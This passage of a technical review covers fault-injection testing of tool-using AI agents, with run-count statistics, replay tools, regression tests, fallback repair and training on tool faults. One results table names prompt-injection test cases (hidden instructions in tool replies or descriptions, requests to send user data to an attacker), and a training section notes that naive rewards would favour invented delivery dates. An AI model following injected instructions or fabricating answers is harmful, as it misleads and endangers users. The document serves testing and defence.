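A tester who runs the agent only once under {O, T} has a 60% chance of seeing it succeed and dropping {O, T} from the search. At the outage rates assumed earlier (2% for the database, 10% for the tracker and 20% for the warehouse page), and if outages are independent, O and T are down while W works in 0.16% of runs. The agent fails in 40% of those, or 0.064% of all runs. All three tools are down in only 0.04% of runs, so the search would move on to {O, T, W} even though it causes fewer wrong replies than the set it dropped.

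### How many runs a fault set needs

If the agent fails under F with probability q, it succeeds in n independent runs with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs that number to be at most 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), rounded up

| Failure rate under the fault set | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
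| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

By the same formula, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, with 95% confidence. Ten successes without a failure rule out rates above about 26%.

Only runs where the fault fired count towards n. If it fires in 71% of runs, as Kraishan's missing-tool fault did, the tester needs about 41 runs to get 29 that count.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex run with a frontier model at $5 to $15, so 29 runs of a single fault set would cost $145 to $435. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials were much simpler and cost $227 in total, or about three cents each.

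Measuring a change in the success rate takes more runs than catching one failure. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. That number fits a drop from 90% to 80% when the tester already knows the 90% rate. If the tester has to measure both rates, the usual formula gives about 210 runs with the fault and 210 without.

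### ReliabilityBench: repeated runs, reworded tasks and tool faults

Aayush Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* measures R(k, ε, λ), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs when the tester rewords the task to degree ε and makes tools fail at intensity λ. Light rewording swaps synonyms, date formats and the order of requirements. Medium rewording adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. At λ = 0.2, about 15% to 20% of tool calls fail, through timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, changed formats or outdated data.

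Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now older models, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two agent designs, and a program judged success from the final state of the simulated records. Including extra tests of single fault types, there were 1,280 runs.

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with medium rewording, and to 84.0% with both medium rewording and faults. The paper is inconsistent about the 96.9% figure, which is the success rate of single runs in the abstract but the rate at which both runs succeed without faults in a chart. The figure equals 155 out of 160, and there were 160 Gemini runs with the original wording if runs with and without faults are counted together.

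Gupta concludes from weak evidence that rate limits do the most damage. In 80 runs with each type of fault, agents succeeded 79 times with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 77 with mixed faults and 75 with rate limits. Even if timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

The benchmark also ran each combination only twice. If a combination fails 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in two runs is 19%. If it fails 40% of the time, the chance is 64%. Two runs were still enough to show some inconsistency. In the travel tasks without faults, one of the agent designs succeeded in 87.5% of runs, but it succeeded both times on only 75% of tasks.

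Both this benchmark and the tests by Rabanser and colleagues inject faults at random. Most of the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested kept nearly all their fault-free accuracy when the fault probability was 20%. Random faults may rarely cut every route at once, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence about p(F) for a well-chosen F.

### Stopping early and choosing where to spend runs

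A tester can save runs by deciding after each one whether to continue. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 60%, with a 5% risk of error either way. A test of fixed size needs about 20 runs. Abraham Wald's sequential test keeps a running score. Each success adds ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, and each failure subtracts ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. The tester stops when the score rises above 2.94 (ln 19) or falls below −2.94.

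Eight successes in a row are therefore enough to conclude that the agent copes with the faults, and three failures in a row are enough to conclude that it does not. On average, the test takes about 12 runs if the true success rate is 90% and about 9 if it is 60%.

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay uses this test and returns "inconclusive" when the evidence supports neither verdict. Bhardwaj reports that it cut the number of trials by 78% in all three scenarios tried, but elsewhere in the same report puts the saving at about 50%. Nobody else appears to have checked either figure on fault sets.

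The tester also has to divide the runs among fault sets. One approach is to add a clause provisionally after the first success, so that the search can continue, and then return to the fault sets that the clause removed, starting with the most likely combinations of outages. In the example, the tester would go back to {O, T} before trusting the clause (W).

Tests of larger fault sets can also replace tests of the smaller sets they contain. If adding faults never helps the agent, p({O}) is at least as high as p({O, T}), so a good result for the pair also applies to each fault alone. Testing the six pairs of tools 29 times each takes 174 runs, compared with 290 for all ten fault sets in the budget. The tester should still spot-check some single faults, because adding a fault can sometimes help an agent.

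### What replay gains and loses

Recording the model's responses and replaying them removes both the model's randomness and the expense of calling it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. Replaying recorded runs needed no model calls and gave identical results 20 times out of 20. A developer can also run some steps live with new code and take the rest from the record. On six small recorded incidents, tests run this way rejected every faulty tool and accepted every repaired one, although the models in those incidents were simulated.

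As in Xu's study, replaying the model's responses tests only the code around the agent, not how the model responds to a new fault. If the tester replays the delivery-date run with T down, the model should receive an error message instead of a date, and the record contains no response to that error.

What happens next depends on how the software looks up responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that finds each one by a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole request. The error message changes the fingerprint, so the lookup finds nothing and the tester knows that no recorded response matches. Chronicle matches responses by call number, giving the third model call the third recorded response, and stops only if the number of calls changes. Otherwise, the replay could return the original reply, with the right date, even though the tracker was down, and the tester would record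 a success that the agent never achieved.

A compromise is to replay the run up to the fault and let the model act live from there. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for reconstructing the first part faithfully:

- The task, starting state, code and settings stay the same.
- The software between recorded points is deterministic.
- The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
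- The software checks that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded result.

This avoids rerunning the opening steps, but it measures p(F) for only one opening. Runs often diverge in the first two steps, so a single opening misses much of the variation. The agent might start with the database in one recorded run and with the mailbox in another, so the tester should continue from several recorded runs.

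The tester must also decide what counts as a faithful replay. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares several standards in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. Runs that differed greatly under a strict standard mostly matched when only the final database and the task checker's result were compared. For LDFI, matching the stored state matters more than matching the text, because the success check and the agent's later calls depend on the stored state.

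*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a live local model with a fixed seed repeats itself exactly if it handles one request at a time. For hosted models, the tool reports how often the replayed actions match the originals. A fixed seed helps with debugging, but it yields only one sample of the agent's behaviour, so a tester must vary the seed to estimate p(F).

### The guarantee that survives

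Molly's guarantee covers every permitted fault set, but someone testing an agent gets a statistical bound, and only for fault sets that were tested or are covered by larger tested sets. After 29 successes in 29 usable runs under {O, T}, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails under those faults less than 10% of the time. The bound depends only on whether each run succeeded, so it holds even if the agent used fallbacks that the tester never identified.

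If the bound for each of six pairs has a 5% risk of being wrong, the risk that at least one is wrong can reach about 26%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the tester needs 46 runs per pair without a failure, or 276 in total.

The bound also assumes that later runs resemble the tested ones, so it applies only to one version of the agent, including its model, prompt, framework and permissions, in one environment. The documentation for *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, warns that hosted models drift and that "re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment". After such a change, the tester can still use the old supports to decide which faults to try first, but the count of successful runs restarts from zero.

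## Using the fault sets to test, repair and train agents

Developers can rerun a confirmed cut after each change as a regression test, to see whether an old weakness has returned. The cut also shows where the agent lacks a fallback, and it can become a training exercise for the model.

### Keeping a cut as a regression test

To make a test repeatable, the tester should record the names of the broken tools, the kind and duration of each fault, the wording of the error messages, the starting state of the databases, the success check and the number of runs. For wrong results, the tester should also list the records that could have exposed the error, since agents often failed to read them in the tests by He and colleagues.

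*AgentCheck* automates a simple version of such a test. It first runs the agent on working tools and saves every reply. It then repeats the task using the saved replies, with one altered, and sends any new calls to the live tools. If the agent fails, the developer adds a fix and repeats the run with the same fault. The software reports "fix_confirmed" if every check that failed before now passes. It ignores checks that had already passed, so a fix that causes a new failure could still get this verdict.

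The table shows how many of ten cases the agents passed for each type of fault. The first column of numbers is the average over five configurations: Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent designs, DeepSeek-v4-pro, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The other columns come from a separate experiment that tested three possible fixes on Llama, the weakest of the five.

| Fault | Average of five | Llama, no fix | Automatic retry | Check of reply format | Filter for hidden instructions |
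|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.6 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Server error | 9.4 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Renamed or missing field | 10.0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Outdated data | 5.0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Two tools disagree | 5.2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Reply to a different question | 4.6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Empty reply without an error | 4.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden instruction in a reply | 10.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
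| Hidden instruction in a tool's description | 9.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Invented fact | 9.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Request to send user data to an attacker | 7.8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Agents did worst on the four faults that return defective data without an error. When a tool returned India's 2011 census figure instead of a current one, three of the five configurations presented it as current. None of the fixes in the table helped much with these faults, though all the fixes together raised the result for empty replies from 1 to 7.

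*AgentCheck* alters only one call, so a retry reaches a working tool and appears to fix the first three faults completely. Even a denied permission disappears on the second attempt, which would rarely happen in practice. A retry would not help in a lasting outage, such as the loss of the order database.

Small differences in the table may be chance. Llama passed 77 of the 120 cases in the main comparison and 72 in the experiment on fixes, before any fix was applied. The filter for hidden instructions also appears to have doubled Llama's score on server errors, although it has no obvious connection to them.

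A pass means only that the agent handled the fault acceptably, for example by admitting that a call had timed out. The agent may not have finished the task. *AgentCheck* injects only one fault at a time, so it would need an extension to test a cut such as {O, T}.

### Finding the missing fallback

A repair has to give the agent a route that uses nothing in the cut. Suppose the tester has confirmed that the agent fails when the order database (O), the tracker (T) and the warehouse page (W) are down. The shop then adds a nightly copy of the order database (D) on a separate server. The agent can now get a tracking number or a dispatch date from D, so the tester expects two new supports, {D, T} and {D, B}, where B is the mailbox.

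If test runs confirm both, {O, T, W} is no longer a cut. But {T, B, W} still is, because each new route needs either the tracker or the mailbox. The shop could instead write the usual delivery time into the order database, next to the dispatch date. O would then be enough on its own, so {T, B, W} would no longer be a cut, but {O, T, W} still would be.

With both repairs, the supports are {O}, {D}, {W} and {B, T}, so the smallest cuts have four faults. The solver can compare possible repairs like this before anyone builds them.

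Sometimes a fallback route exists but the agent doesn't take it reliably. If the agent opens the warehouse page in only 60% of runs under {O, T}, adding a line to the prompt that names the page may be enough to fix this.

### Searching again after each change

A repair can change routes it wasn't meant to affect. A prompt that recommends the warehouse page may stop the agent from looking in the mailbox, and a new model may use neither. The tester therefore has to recheck the stored supports before relying on the cuts computed from them.

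Breaking every tool outside a support is an efficient way to check it. For the original four supports, injecting {B, W} checks {O, T}, {T, W} checks {O, B}, {O, W} checks {B, T}, and {O, T, B} checks {W}. If the agent succeeds under all four injections, and if adding faults never helps it, these tests also cover each fault alone and every pair of faults. At 29 runs each, they take 116 runs, compared with 174 for testing the six pairs.

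When the agent fails one of these checks, the tester removes that clause from the formula and the solver proposes new cuts. The loop repeats until the remaining cuts are too unlikely or too expensive to be worth repairing.

### Episodes with a route and episodes without one

Developers can also use fault sets to train the model itself, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, and each attempt is called an episode. A program gives each episode a score, called a reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

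Under {O, T}, the warehouse page still works, so the agent can learn to find it, and the reward should go to a correct date. Under {O, T, W}, the tester knows of no route to the date, so the agent should reply that it could not establish the date, and the reward must credit that reply. Suppose a correct date earns 1 point and a blind guess is right one time in five. Guessing then earns 0.2 points on average, so training would favour invented dates if an honest reply earned nothing.

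Rewarding honest admissions of failure in every episode would cause the opposite problem, because the agent could give up at once. The tester can avoid this by rewarding them only in episodes without a known route. The agent can't tell which kind of episode it is in until it has tried the page. If the two kinds are equally common, an agent that gives up after O and T fail earns 0.5 on average, while one that then opens the page and admits failure only if that fails too earns 1.

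The label "no route" can be wrong, because the agent may improvise a route. A correct date in an episode with this label should also earn the reward if the trace shows where the date came from. In that case, the tester should add the new support and relabel the episode.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, built training episodes on nearly the same distinction. In some, the original tool recovers if the agent retries. In others, one tool stays blocked and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the rest, no route remains. They left out a reward for stopping correctly because they feared it would teach agents to stop too early, so an episode without a route earns at most partial credit for completing some of the required actions. The share of episodes in which the agent handed the problem over rose from 23.7% to 33.3% during training, but they don't treat this as evidence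 that it learned when to stop.

### What training on tool faults has achieved

The main model in *Bench2Robust*, Qwen3-4B, trained on 937 customer-service tasks. Half of the attempts at each task had no faults. In the other half, each call to an unblocked tool had a 40% chance of one of nine faults, up to a limit per episode. The test used 402 new tasks but the same nine faults.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with unclear or changing user requests and faulty tool replies. Training began without faults. Whenever the success rates with and without faults came within five percentage points, the software made the faults harder and more common, up to half of the attempts.

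In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training transfers to unseen faults. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with misspelled requests, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions, but no errors from running tools. They then made the first tool call fail with a timeout or one of five other errors.

| Study and test | Compared with | Success with faults | Success without faults |
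|---|---|---|---|
| *Bench2Robust*, 402 new shop tasks | The untrained model | 20.1% → 26.4% | 64.3% → 64.5% |
| *Learning to Act under Noise*, Qwen3-8B on shop tasks | The same training without faults | 31.8% → 36.4% | 46.5% → 47.6% |
| *AgentRobustBench*, unseen tool errors | The same training without faults | 32.3% → 41.2% | 63.8% → 64.3% |

None of the three lost measurable accuracy on fault-free tasks. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, both models scored 0.5 to 3 points higher on these tasks in all six task areas. But its test faults were similar in kind to its training faults, so the result is weak evidence about unseen kinds of fault.

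The gain in *AgentRobustBench* is the best evidence of transfer, but it is narrow. The tasks had a single turn, and the agent got full credit for calling the right tool again after one error. The training made the model less likely to give up after an error, which would not help it find another route during an outage. After this training, the model lost 23.1 points to tool errors, about the same as the 23.7 the original model lost before any tool training. Training on fault-free tasks had raised that loss to 31.5.

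In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They collected over 50,000 examples of recovery from injected faults, written with GPT-5. They report recovery rates above 79% on unseen errors, but the figures they give for this match those for their main benchmark. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the answers. Much of the gain came from a list of recovery examples that the agent could consult while working. Without it, one model's recovery rate fell from 89.7% to 61.4%.

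Injecting too many faults during training can make agents perform worse. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, agents trained with faults in every attempt succeeded on 14.8% of a fault-free set of delivery tasks, compared with 21.3% for agents trained without faults. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a similar decline when 10% of tool calls failed at random during training, and attributes it to a shortage of successful attempts to learn from.

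Telling the agent about its fallbacks may work better than training it. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues added a note to an untrained model's prompt listing recovery rules, which tools could replace each other, and how often recovery had worked. Success with faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9%, more than with training alone, and training plus the note reached 40.8%. They updated the recovery rates after each test task using the benchmark's verdict, which an agent in real use might not have, but most of the benefit remained when the rates were kept fixed. The confirmed supports from a lineage search could supply the list of replacement tools.

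### Would chosen faults train better than random ones?

None of these studies compares faults chosen by search with random ones. *Bench2Robust* picks the blocked tool at random from a set of equivalents. *SENTINEL* (2026) comes closer to targeted training because it builds new tasks from the agent's failed runs, but it doesn't inject faults selected from successful runs.

A fair comparison needs at least three groups of agents, all starting from the same model. One would train on random fault sets, one on single faults, and one on cuts computed from lineage. A fourth group, trained without faults, would show what ordinary training achieves. Every group should get the same total number of runs, and the lineage group's total must include the runs it uses to find and confirm cuts.

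The tester should also choose the random faults carefully. In Kraishan's tests, faults aimed at a particular tool often never fired, and those that did came later than timeouts, at a median of step 5 instead of step 2. If random faults often hit tools the agent never calls, the random group is a weak baseline for the lineage group. The tester should therefore choose random faults from tools the agent uses, match their timing and number to the lineage group's, and keep the same share of episodes without a route. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) shares one set of random seeds across the methods it compares, which would also suit the final test.

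That test should use new tasks, fault sets that no group has trained on, and at least one unfamiliar kind of fault, such as wrong results if the agents trained on outages. The gains above are typically about five percentage points. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% with 80% probability takes about 1,500 test runs per group. Each group also needs several training runs, because repeating the same training can produce a different model.

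Training on fault sets computed from lineage could work less well than training on random faults. The computed sets are hard by design, so the agent may succeed too rarely to learn anything from them, whereas random faults also supply easier episodes. For one of the seven bugs Molly found, random injection needed fewer runs, so good targeting doesn't always save runs.

### When the method is worth its cost

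Testing each fault alone and each pair of faults takes n(n + 1)/2 fault sets for n tools, or 78 for twelve tools. At 29 runs per set, that is 2,262 runs. At three cents a run, the tests cost about $68, so a tester can skip the lineage, the formula and the solver. At $5 to $15 a run, they cost roughly $11,000 to $34,000, and a search that avoids most of the sets can save enough money to justify building it.

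The method also needs a task with redundancy. A tester can check for this easily by breaking each tool used in a successful run, one at a time. If every such fault reliably stops the agent, every minimal cut has one fault and there is nothing left to search for. The search is useful when the agent survives several of these faults, because it can then look for combinations that stop the agent.

An unreliable success check is another reason to prefer plain testing, because a wrongly accepted answer then spoils the result for only one fault set, whereas in lineage-driven fault injection it adds a false support to the formula.
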